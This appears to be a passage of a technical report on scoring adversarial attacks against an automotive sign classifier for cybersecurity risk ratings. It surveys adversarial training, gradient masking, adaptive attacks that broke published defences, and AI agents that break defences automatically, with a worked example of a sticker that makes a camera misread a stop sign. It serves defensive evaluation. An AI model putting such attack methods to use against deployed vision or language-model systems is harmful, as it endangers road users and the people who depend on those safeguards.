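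The same method works with queries instead of seconds. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which applies survival analysis to language models, gives formulas for several common curves. One is the log-normal curve,

S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ sets the median and σ sets the spread. RIBA's median of 50 and mean of 107 correspond to μ = 3.91 and σ = 1.23. On this curve, about 3% of the pictures, or roughly 290 of the 9,498, would still resist after 500 queries. If every query had the same chance of success and the median were still 50, only 9 pictures would be left. The true number depends on the actual curve, which is another reason to publish it.

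In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) applied accelerated failure time models to ResNet image classifiers with 18 to 152 layers. In these models, each property of the classifier or the attack multiplies the survival time by some factor. Deeper networks survived slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to process each picture, so an attacker with a faster computer could cancel that gain.

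They also compared the attacker's cost with the developer's:

TRASH score = training time per picture / expected attack time per picture

One proposed test divides the computing time used to train a model by the time needed to find an error, and classes the model as broken if the result is above 1. For a feasibility rating, the attack time itself is more useful than this ratio. A model that costs $1 million to train and $10,000 to attack fails the test, while one that costs $1 to train and $2 to attack passes, although almost anyone could afford the second attack.

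A follow-up study, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, by Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), used a fast white-box attack and three types of graphics card. The attack reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The survival models predicted failure probabilities with an average error of about 1%. Model speed mattered nearly as much for survival time as perturbation size, while longer training made no noticeable difference. Meyers writes in the thesis that models that take several dollars to train can be compromised for pennies.

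To get these timings, the researchers timed a batch of 100 pictures and assumed that each took an equal share, although they accept that some are almost certainly easier to attack than others. The result is a reasonable estimate of the average time per picture, but it cannot show how quickly an attacker could break the easiest one.

For most ratings, differences in computing time are too small to matter. The car table gives 0 points for anything up to a day, so a one-second attack and a 20-hour attack score the same. This limits the credit for defences that slow the attacker down, such as the one in *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024), which aims to make adaptive attacks take longer. A slowdown counts for more if the attacker has to run the attack many times during development. Two hundred runs of 20 hours each take 167 days on one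 computer and score 17 points, but if the runs don't depend on each other's results, an attacker who can rent 200 computers can finish within a day.

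## How much credit adversarial training earns in benchmark tests

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against evasion attacks. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers for the attacked images. On public benchmarks, this cuts the success rate of a strong standard attack from 100% to between 20% and 55%. An analyst who sees such a drop will want to lower the attack feasibility rating, and the size of that reduction is the credit for the defence. The credit depends largely on assumptions, because the benchmarks do not measure whether the attacker has to work harder.

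### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep a model's average error small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small after an attacker has changed every image as harmfully as the perturbation budget allows. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation, a minimum-maximum problem:

minimise over θ: (1/N) × Σₙ max over δₙ of loss(f(xₙ + δₙ; θ), yₙ), with ‖δₙ‖ ≤ ε

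Here θ stands for the model's weights, N for the number of training images, xₙ for one image and yₙ for its correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation δₙ, whose size may not exceed the budget ε. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer f gets worse. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between the two halves of the problem:

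1. Maximise. With the weights fixed, change the pixels of each image in small steps that increase the loss, without exceeding ε. This is normally the PGD attack.
2. Minimise. With the attacked images fixed, change the weights a little to reduce the loss on them. Each image keeps its correct label.
3. Repeat with new images, because the changed weights have different weak spots.

The first step greatly increases the computation that training requires. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs eleven rounds of computation instead of one. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) put the total at 100 to over 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. That range presumably also reflects larger networks and longer runs.

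PGD usually finds a harmful perturbation, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst one. Unlike a model with a certified defence, an adversarially trained model can therefore do well throughout training and still fail against a better attack. The developer also has to choose ε and the type of distance in advance, and the model learns to resist attacks within those limits.

### Benchmark results since 2019

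The main public record is *RobustBench*, a leaderboard and model collection by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. They test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table below, the attack success rate follows from the other two figures.

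| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, budget 8/255** | | | |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 (2019) | 87.0% | 49.3% | 43% |
| WideResNet-28-10 with extra unlabelled data (2019) | 89.7% | 59.5% | 34% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 92.2% | 66.6% | 28% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24% |
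| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% | 21% |
| **ImageNet, budget 4/255** | | | |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.6% | 29.2% | 53% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (2020) | 68.5% | 38.1% | 44% |
| XCiT-L12 (2022) | 73.8% | 47.6% | 35% |
| Swin-L (current leader) | 78.6% | 59.7% | 24% |

Robust accuracy has doubled on ImageNet, but progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a 2024 model as number one, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no CIFAR-10 entries newer than 2024. (Bunzel names another 2024 model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.3%, but the RobustBench table gives it 73.1%.) Researchers may have run out of easy gains, or they may have stopped submitting models.

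Developers' own figures tend to be higher than these. For one CIFAR-10 model from 2020, the developers reported a robust accuracy of 58%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 53.4%. A test report in which "PGD" is the only attack listed may therefore overstate the defence's robust accuracy by several percentage points, even against attacks that aren't tailored to it.

The leaderboard is also limited to models that give an attacker usable gradients (information about which pixel changes raise the loss), use no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often obstruct the standard attacks without making the model more robust. Croce and colleagues argue that AutoAttack estimates robustness accurately in most cases for models that follow the rules, and they invite adaptive attacks as a further check. A supplier can't rely on that argument if it puts a random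 filter in front of an adversarially trained network.

Robustness reduces clean accuracy, by an amount that depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The CIFAR-10 leader is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the table, but that network is smaller and older. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with several ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were on average 12.0 points below the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. The architecture matching is approximate because Bunzel had to use a related architecture's accuracy for about half of the models.

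A loss of 7.6 points in clean accuracy means 76 more misread pictures in every 1,000, with no attacker involved. These errors belong in the car's accident analysis, not in an attack feasibility rating, so an analyst who looks only at the TARA will miss them. The loss varies between models. One benchmark entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

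### When the attack differs from the training

Each leaderboard figure holds for one budget. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. In Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment, the attack success rate against the 2019 ResNet-50 from the table tripled between budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The leader's 73.7% must therefore drop to 10% or less somewhere between 8/255 and 0.5. A car supplier would need to find out where, because the leaderboard does not show it.

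Changing the type of distance matters as much. CIFAR-10 has a second ranking for L2 perturbations with a budget of 0.5, where the leader keeps 85.0% robust accuracy. Bunzel points out that the L2 budget is the weaker threat, so 85.0% is not evidence of a better defence than 73.7%. Each budget also allows changes that the other forbids. Changing a single number in the picture by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit. Shifting every number by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity budget but gives more than three times the allowed L2 distance.

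A sticker exceeds both limits, so a high place on either ranking is no evidence that a model resists adversarial patches. Adversarial training might still help, but only tests with patches would show whether it does.

Models have done poorly when researchers tested them against many types of attack. *Auto-ART* summarises a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case robustness across the attacks was below random guessing. The significance of this result depends on the strongest settings, since a large enough perturbation defeats any model. Still, it suggests that a successful defence against one attack is weak evidence of robustness to the worst of nine.

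Training a network against one kind of disturbance can even make it less accurate on another. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when accuracy is averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, but that average is a poor guide for a camera that has to read signs in fog. One robust model in the table of corruption results averages 82.8%, against 73.5% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, however, an adversarially trained network scores 36.1%, below the 39.5% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

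### The rating expected after controls

The car industry's draft specification ISO/SAE PAS 8475 introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF), a way to state how much a defence should achieve. Lightman, who co-chairs the group writing the specification, defines TAF in *Overview of PAS 8475* as the attack feasibility rating expected for an item or component after cybersecurity controls are in place. In her example, a carmaker orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and asks for "TAF 1" on the component's communication path, meaning that the controls must reduce the feasibility of that attack path to medium. The supplier can choose how to achieve this, and the carmaker does not have to reveal the design of the rest of the vehicle.

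*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes TAF as a way to specify the expected strength of controls. The same draft develops cybersecurity assurance levels, which concern the rigor of engineering work. Strength and rigor can differ, since a team could test an adversarially trained network carefully and find it easy to attack, or report that it is strong after a careless test.

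The specification, which Wooderson had expected in the first quarter of 2026, was still unpublished late that year. The German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), is for a draft dated July 2026. The British committee's project list, BSI's *AUE/32/1*, shows the specification at the approval stage, the last before publication. The same list gives 25 November 2026 as the publication date of a companion report on cybersecurity verification and validation. TAF will appear only in an informative annex, so using it will be optional.

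A carmaker might demand TAF 1 for the sign classifier against the sticker attack. The supplier would then have to show that the defence adds the 6 points the undefended classifier needs to reach a medium rating. As Lightman and Wooderson present it, TAF gives the supplier a target but no method for deciding whether adversarial training has reached it. The supplier also controls only part of the score, because factors such as how easily someone can reach a road sign do not depend on the network.

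The tester's independence is likely to matter here, because the team that trained a network has an interest in a low attack success rate. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) proposes tying the assessor's independence to the assurance level. At the middle level, the assessor would come from outside the responsible team, and at the highest level from outside the department. A carmaker could ask for the same separation between the people who train the network and those who attack it in tests.

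### Which factor the training changes

Suppose a standard patch attack on the sign classifier succeeds in 95% of test scenes before adversarial training and in 40% afterwards. That is a large improvement, but none of the five factors is rated from a success rate, so each factor's rating needs its own argument.

A lower attack success rate would most obviously affect elapsed time. If outcomes are independent, an attacker needs on average 1.05 scenes per success at a 95% success rate and 2.5 at 40%. Even if every failure added a full week of work, the attack would take two and a half weeks instead of one. The elapsed time score would rise from 1 point to 4 and the total from 8 to 11, which is still high feasibility. In practice, a failure should add much less time, because the attacker can reuse the surrogate model for the next design or scene.

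An example in the RobustBench documentation shows how little computing time an attacker may need to fool a robust model whose weights they have. Croce and colleagues run a shortened AutoAttack on 50 pictures, using the 2019 WideResNet-28-10 from the table. The model classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack. The first attack makes it misclassify 19 of these within 10 seconds, and the second adds one more, bringing the total time to 17 seconds. Because of adversarial training, the model still correctly classifies 26 pictures that an ordinary network would almost certainly get wrong under attack, but the attacker has 20 adversarial examples.

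Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, also found that a good choice of settings helped the attacker more than extra computing. They attacked support vector machines, an older, simpler type of classifier that is quick to train, using artificial data and records of network intrusions and social media accounts. They ran PGD with many combinations of step size, perturbation size, number of steps and batch size. The error an attack caused had a correlation of 0.54 with step size but only 0.18 with running time. A computer with many processor cores can search the settings automatically.

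Meyers and colleagues then retrained the models for 20 rounds, adding successful adversarial examples to the training data each time. The models resisted the strongest attack better, but some old attacks still worked, and finding a strong new attack took milliseconds. Error on unattacked data rose from 0.02% to roughly 50%, no better than random guessing between two classes. They conclude that retraining is unsuitable for safety-critical uses of these models and unlikely to meet the risk-reduction standards of ISO 26262.

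The collapse in accuracy probably does not apply to sign recognition. Meyers and colleagues labelled every added example "malicious", even when it closely resembled harmless data, which makes the two classes harder to separate. In min-max training, an attacked stop sign keeps the label "stop sign", and the leading CIFAR-10 model still classifies 93.7% of clean images correctly. The attacks were also all white-box. The finding about time is harder to dismiss because it agrees with the 17 seconds reported above.

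The expertise rating changes only if the public attack code is no longer good enough. The knowledge rating changes if the attacker needs to know how the supplier trained the network, perhaps because attacks designed on an ordinary surrogate no longer transfer. Both changes are plausible and could be tested, but a drop in one standard attack's success rate from 95% to 40% doesn't establish either. The ratings for window of opportunity and equipment stay the same unless building a robust surrogate takes more computing power than one workstation can provide.

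### Re-scoring the sign classifier

An analyst who wants to give credit might nevertheless re-score the invented example like this:

| Factor | Undefended | After training | Assumption behind the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 | 4 | Preparing a robust surrogate and trying more designs takes up to a month |
| Specialist expertise | 3 | 6 | Published code no longer produces a usable patch, so an expert has to redesign the attack |
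| Knowledge of the item | 3 | 7 | The attacker needs confidential details of the training, such as the budget and the kinds of attack used |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | The sign is as easy to reach as before |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | A computer with a graphics card and a colour printer are still enough |
| **Total** | **8 (high)** | **18 (medium)** | |

The 10 extra points would satisfy TAF 1, but they are justified only if the supplier trained and tested the network with patches. If the training used faint changes to every pixel and the 40% was measured with the same kind of attack, the test provides no evidence about stickers, and the score should stay at 8.

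The time score of 4 points is a guess in the middle of a wide range. If an ordinary surrogate takes two hours to train, a robust one would take about a day with a ten-step attack inside the training loop, or 8 to 83 days on one computer by Raff and colleagues' factor of 100 to 1,000. The upper end would score 17 points, but an attacker can shorten the training by renting more computers, so 4 points is defensible.

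The expertise score is the weakest of the three. The test used a standard attack, which worked in 40% of scenes without any redesign. An attacker who can choose the junction therefore still needs only proficient skill (3 points). An expert is needed if the threat scenario requires more reliability than the public code provides, for example when the attacker has one chance at a particular car.

Rating the required knowledge as confidential is also doubtful, because the general recipes for adversarial training are public. Anyone can load a robust model from the RobustBench collection with one line of code. Those models recognise animals and household objects rather than road signs, but an attacker could use one as a starting point for a surrogate. The supplier could measure how much harder secrecy makes an attack by giving the training details to one test team and withholding them from another.

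Scoring both time and knowledge may also count the same obstacle twice. An attacker who has the confidential details might finish in a week, which gives 1 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 15 points. One who lacks them might spend a month trying different surrogates, which gives 4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 14. The easier path sets the rating, so the total is 14 and feasibility is only just medium. If the attack doesn't need an expert, the two paths score 12 and 11, and feasibility is high for both. The credit for adversarial training then depends entirely on the claim that public code is no longer enough, which the test result contradicts for any attacker who can choose the scene. Even where the claim holds, an adaptive attack could later disprove it.

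### Controls outside the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not pay for robust models yet. Their cost model compares an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z, when a fraction p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as clean ones, which favours the robust model. If all errors cost the same, the two break even at

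z = A × p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points, so it must reach 94.05%. Bunzel's average loss of 7.6 points would be justified only if attacks made up at least 8% of all inputs, which seems implausible for road signs.

Raff and colleagues accept that an attack may do orders of magnitude more harm than an ordinary error. If attacks are one input in a million, the same reasoning with unequal harms implies that a successful attack must be about 87,000 times as harmful as an ordinary error for adversarial training to be worthwhile. That ratio may be plausible, because an ordinary misreading of one picture often does no harm before the next picture corrects it, whereas an attack could cause a collision. Whether the model favors adversarial training depends on the actual ratio, which nobody has measured.

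They suggest changing the system around the model instead. A company can restrict who may submit inputs, add hand-written rules, replace the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, or check random samples of its decisions. In one fraud they discuss, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. In-person registration and a cryptographic key would have been a better remedy than a more robust face recogniser. They also cite experiments in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. Keeping the model secret may therefore lower the success rate about as much as adversarial training does, without the loss of accuracy, though this comparison is rough because the experiments differ.

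This argument fits cars less well than web services. Raff and colleagues consider robust models most useful after a data theft, or when users have the product and can take it apart. The second case includes a camera unit on a workbench. They also recommend robustness work for companies that supply models to other companies, as the maker of the sign classifier does. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest route if companies secure only the other routes.

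An analyst can describe the effect of system-level controls on attack effort more easily than that of adversarial training. Suppose the car also stops wherever its map shows a stop sign. At a mapped junction, the sticker alone then achieves nothing, even if it still fools the network 95% of the time, and the attacker has to alter the map as well. If that takes an expert (6) a week (1) with confidential knowledge (7) and difficult access (10), the total is 24 points and the feasibility is low, which is better than the 18 points for adversarial training.

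But this score is as much an assumption as the other. An attacker could look for a junction missing from the map, or a temporary stop sign at roadworks, where the original attack still scores 8. The threat scenario therefore keeps its high rating under the easiest-path rule. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no ready benchmarks for whole systems, and they judged their remedies by reasoning through eight published cases without attacking the repaired systems. Random checks have a similar gap. If 3,000 sampled decisions include no attack, the true share is probably below one in 1,000, but that is little help in judging the risk from a single sticker at a single junction. To earn credit for the map check, the supplier would have to measure how many stop signs are missing from the map and have someone try to find one.

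## What adaptive attacks do to the credit given to defences

The benchmark figures for adversarial training come from standard attacks, which testers run the same way against every model. A real attacker can study a defence and target its weak points. When researchers have done this to published defences, much of the originally reported robustness has disappeared. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, but an adaptive test can still remove the credit it was given in the sign-classifier example.

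### How a weak defence can stop a standard attack

PGD and similar attacks use the model's gradient to decide how to change each pixel. Suppose a supplier adds a step that rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the network. The rounding usually removes a tiny change, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The test report shows a low attack success rate, even though some small changes would still fool the network. An attacker who knows about the rounding can estimate the direction another way and find them.

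This effect is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design causes the masking, and describes three ways this happens. Rounding or numerical errors can make the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness in the defence can change it from one calculation to the next. A very long chain of computation can shrink it to almost nothing or make it explode.

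Masking can also be accidental. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network whose internal scores were so large that the computer rounded almost the whole gradient to zero. One of the four attacks in their AutoAttack suite reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while all four together reduced it to 40.2%. An analyst who had seen only the weaker result would have credited the network with nearly twice the robustness that the full suite measured. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's answers, made PGD far more effective.

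### What an adaptive evaluation does differently

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies the finished defence to work out which attack could defeat it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the most important part of any paper on a defence, and existing attacks with default settings as insufficient. The tester attacks the complete system, including any filters, and changes the quantity the attack maximises if the usual one no longer leads to errors.

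The tester also assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A new random number for each image can meet both conditions, but a supplier's training recipe does not meet the first, because replacing it would mean training a new network and updating every car. This is a reason to be cautious about awarding knowledge points for a defence's design.

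Carlini and colleagues list checks that can reveal a badly run attack:

- An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step.
- A larger perturbation budget should raise the success rate, which should reach 100% when the budget is unlimited.
- A white-box attack should do better than black-box attacks and random noise.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate any further.
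- The tester should count an image as broken if any attack succeeded on it, instead of reporting only the single best attack.

Two published defences show how useful the checks are. The first, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a series of on-off steps. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but a black-box attack using images designed on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. The second defence combined several networks and kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. Its developers had plotted accuracy against budget and taken the curve as evidence against masking.

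An analyst can use the checks to reject a test report but not to accept one. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy the whole list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat five such warning signs as a sufficient test for gradient masking, although the signs miss some cases.

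Calling a test "adaptive" doesn't show how much credit the defence deserves. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a defence against query attacks on image classifiers. Its developers tested it against an attacker who sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end, and found it as effective as the best existing defence. That test is adaptive, but it covers only one tactic, which the defenders chose themselves.

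### Before-and-after figures

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partially while staying within the original papers' perturbation budgets.

By 2020, nearly all developers of defences ran their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many published defences would fail, but they did report every defence they initially selected.

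Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without adapting it to any of them. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than in the model's original paper. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. Many developers' own tests had therefore been weaker than a good standard attack.

The examples below all use CIFAR-10, mostly with a budget of about 8/255:

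| Defence | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Robust accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Athalye and colleagues** | | |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image first | 46% | 9% |
| **Tramèr and colleagues** | | |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which deliberately disrupts gradients, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
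| Several networks combined by error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ (budget 0.01) | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images | 57% | 44% |
| **Croce and Hein** | | |
| A 2019 model by Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% |

Some of these reductions took little ingenuity. The original evaluation of the networks trained to differ used only 10 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per image. A different published attack then reduced it to 0%. By ENISA's definitions, changing these settings is proficient work (3 points), and recognising the need for a different kind of attack is the only step that comes close to expert work (6 points).

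Another of the 13 defences used three networks, four scoring terms and heavy randomness. It misclassified some unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit one of them until the answer was wrong. A layman could do that, even though the standard attacks in the original paper had failed.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 such defences with adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports tests of ten defences for language-model agents across five models and concludes that tests with fixed attacks often overestimate how well a defence works.

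### Why adversarial training lost less

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Madry and colleagues claimed for adversarial training, and two years later AutoAttack lowered it by only 3 points. In the original papers, Wang and Zhang's model appeared to be 20 points more robust than Madry's, but under AutoAttack it was 17 points less robust.

The likely reason is that this kind of training leaves the gradient usable and exposes the model to strong attacks from the start. *The Attacker Moves Second* draws the same lesson from image models. Training on weak or precomputed attacks fails quickly against an adaptive attacker. Training that searches for new perturbations at every step gives meaningful robustness, but only to the types of attack used in the search.

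The label "adversarial training" therefore does not justify credit by itself. Two of the worst results in the table came from adversarially trained models. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training ended at 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone, and k-Winners-Take-All ended near zero. Tramèr and colleagues explain that if the attack used in training cannot get past the added component, the model learns to resist only a weak attack. An analyst should not add credit for a filter to credit for adversarial training unless someone has attacked the two together.

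One of the 13 defences was a new form of adversarial training, with a separate detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done everything right and expected it to resist. Their attack cut its accuracy from the 55% originally measured to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. The original attack was weaker because it used part of its perturbation budget on an unnecessary aim.

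Robustness figures that stay stable under adaptive attacks are good evidence that adversarial training reduces the attack success rate, but much weaker evidence about how much effort an attack takes. AutoAttack still succeeds on about half of the images that Madry's model classifies correctly when not attacked.

### What successful and failed attacks establish

If a team breaks a defence with work rated at 12 points, the attack path cannot be rated higher than 12, because another attacker could do the same. This limit applies only to attackers with the same access, and a successful attack with digital images does not limit the rating of an attack with printed patches.

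A failed attack shows only that testers with a certain level of skill did not succeed in the time they had. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to rule out every way past a defence, because an attacker needs only one. One of the ICLR defences resized and padded each image at random. It kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its developers ran, and they dismissed a more thorough one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack over the full range of random changes, and accuracy fell to zero.

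Because a failure means so little without its context, testers should report how hard they tried:

- **Hours.** The report should separate working time from computing time and include abandoned attempts.
- **Skill.** It should state whether the testers had broken similar defences before and whether they changed the attack or only its settings.
- **Access.** It should list what the supplier provided, such as weights, source code, training details or a camera unit.

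Access can considerably change how long an attack takes. Carlini and colleagues mention that re-implementing the ICLR defences took five times as long as attacking them. If an attack takes a week with the supplier's code, an outsider who first had to rebuild the defence might need six weeks. In the car table, one week scores 1 point and six weeks scores 17. But the outsider may not need to rebuild the defence if a surrogate or a second-hand camera is good enough.

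Some recent studies clearly state the limits they place on the attacker. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defence's instructions and decision rules, has no access to its weights, and gets at most 10 rounds of queries. An analyst rating an attack on a car would also want to know whether the defence still holds after 1,000 rounds, which this test doesn't show.

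### AI agents that attack defences

The skill needed for an adaptive attack is falling because AI agents can do some of the work. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language-model agents could break 51 implementations of image defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack counted as successful if it pushed robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy.

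The agent that did best against the 51 real defences broke 11 of them. Another broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only about 13% of the real defences. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so agents using current models can probably do better.

The best agent on real code got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a form it could attack, obtained gradients for 22, and successfully attacked 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacked. Listing those 16 as "not broken" would be correct but would not be evidence of their robustness.

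The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and the runs took no more than 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card. That would score 1 point for time and 0 for equipment. The expertise score could also fall, because a proficient user with an agent may be able to do an expert's work.

Agents may also invent better general attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and it calls this a lower bound on what research agents can do. The result doesn't carry over directly to road signs, but it suggests that an expertise score based on what human specialists could do in 2020 is out of date. *Claudini* also makes a reasonable case for including such agents when testing a defence.

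### Three policies for granting credit

One policy is to give a defence no points unless its robustness has been proved. Developers tested their defences and conferences accepted the papers, but outsiders then broke most of the defences they examined. Carlini and colleagues, in their 2019 guidelines, call robustness a negative goal because the defender must show that no attack works. No number of failed attacks can show that. A car may also stay on the road for 15 years, much longer than many defences have lasted before being broken.

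Under this policy, an adversarially trained network would get the same rating as an undefended one, so the supplier would have little reason to use adversarial training. The 2019 guidelines also estimate that the best unproven defences often offer orders of magnitude more robustness than provable ones. And a TARA does not require proof that other controls work, such as a supplier's access rules for keeping thieves away from its model files.

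A second policy gives credit only for robustness that survives adaptive testing. Smartcard laboratories similarly rate a card by attacking it. The policy rewards suppliers whose defences work. Madry's adversarial training would keep nearly all of its measured robustness, while k-Winners-Take-All would lose all of its robustness.

The weakness of giving credit for surviving an adaptive attack is that the result depends on the tester. Most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already survived some adaptive test by their own developers. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests a layered defence for language models that look up documents, describes its own adaptive attacker as minimal and adds that a repaired detector might survive this attacker but fail against the next. This credit should therefore require an attack by an independent team that puts in a minimum amount of effort.

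The remaining policy is provisional credit with an expiry date. The main argument for it is that attackers learn while a fixed defence stays the same. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes this imbalance for language-model agents, and the imbalance applies equally to a network installed in a car. The RobustBench leaderboard already treats its figures as provisional in much the same way. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy, so a stronger attack can correct a figure after publication. An analyst could let credit lapse after a year unless a new team has tried and failed to break the defence, and withdraw it at once if someone publishes a working attack.

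But any expiry date is arbitrary, and an attack may appear the day after a renewal, when the cars are already on the road. The policy helps only if the supplier can then retrain the network or add another control.

Adaptive testing and expiry dates work well together, because the test can determine how many points a defence earns and the date can limit how long it keeps them. This combination seems the most defensible for a network that the supplier can update remotely. If the impact is severe and updates are impractical, it is safer to give no credit unless there is a proof, since nobody could do much after learning that the defence had failed.

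### The sign classifier after an adaptive test

The hypothetical sign classifier scored 8 points without a defence and 18 after adversarial training, and the 18 points gave it a medium rating. The higher score was based on the assumption that an attacker would need a month, an expert and confidential details of the training. Suppose the carmaker hires an independent team to check those assumptions. The team gets the integration notes that any customer receives and buys a camera unit.

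The team uses an adversarially trained surrogate instead of an ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues recommend this in their 2019 guidelines because adversarial examples from such models transfer well. The testers download a public robust model, retrain it on photographs of road signs, and run published patch code on it. Within a week they have a printed patch that makes the camera misread a stop sign at one junction.

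| Factor | After the standard test | After the adaptive test | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 | A week was enough, because a public robust model gave the team a head start |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 3 | The published code worked after changes to its settings |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 3 | Public training recipes replaced the supplier's confidential details |
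| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | The sign is as easy to reach as before |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | Retraining the robust surrogate took a specialized server with several graphics cards |
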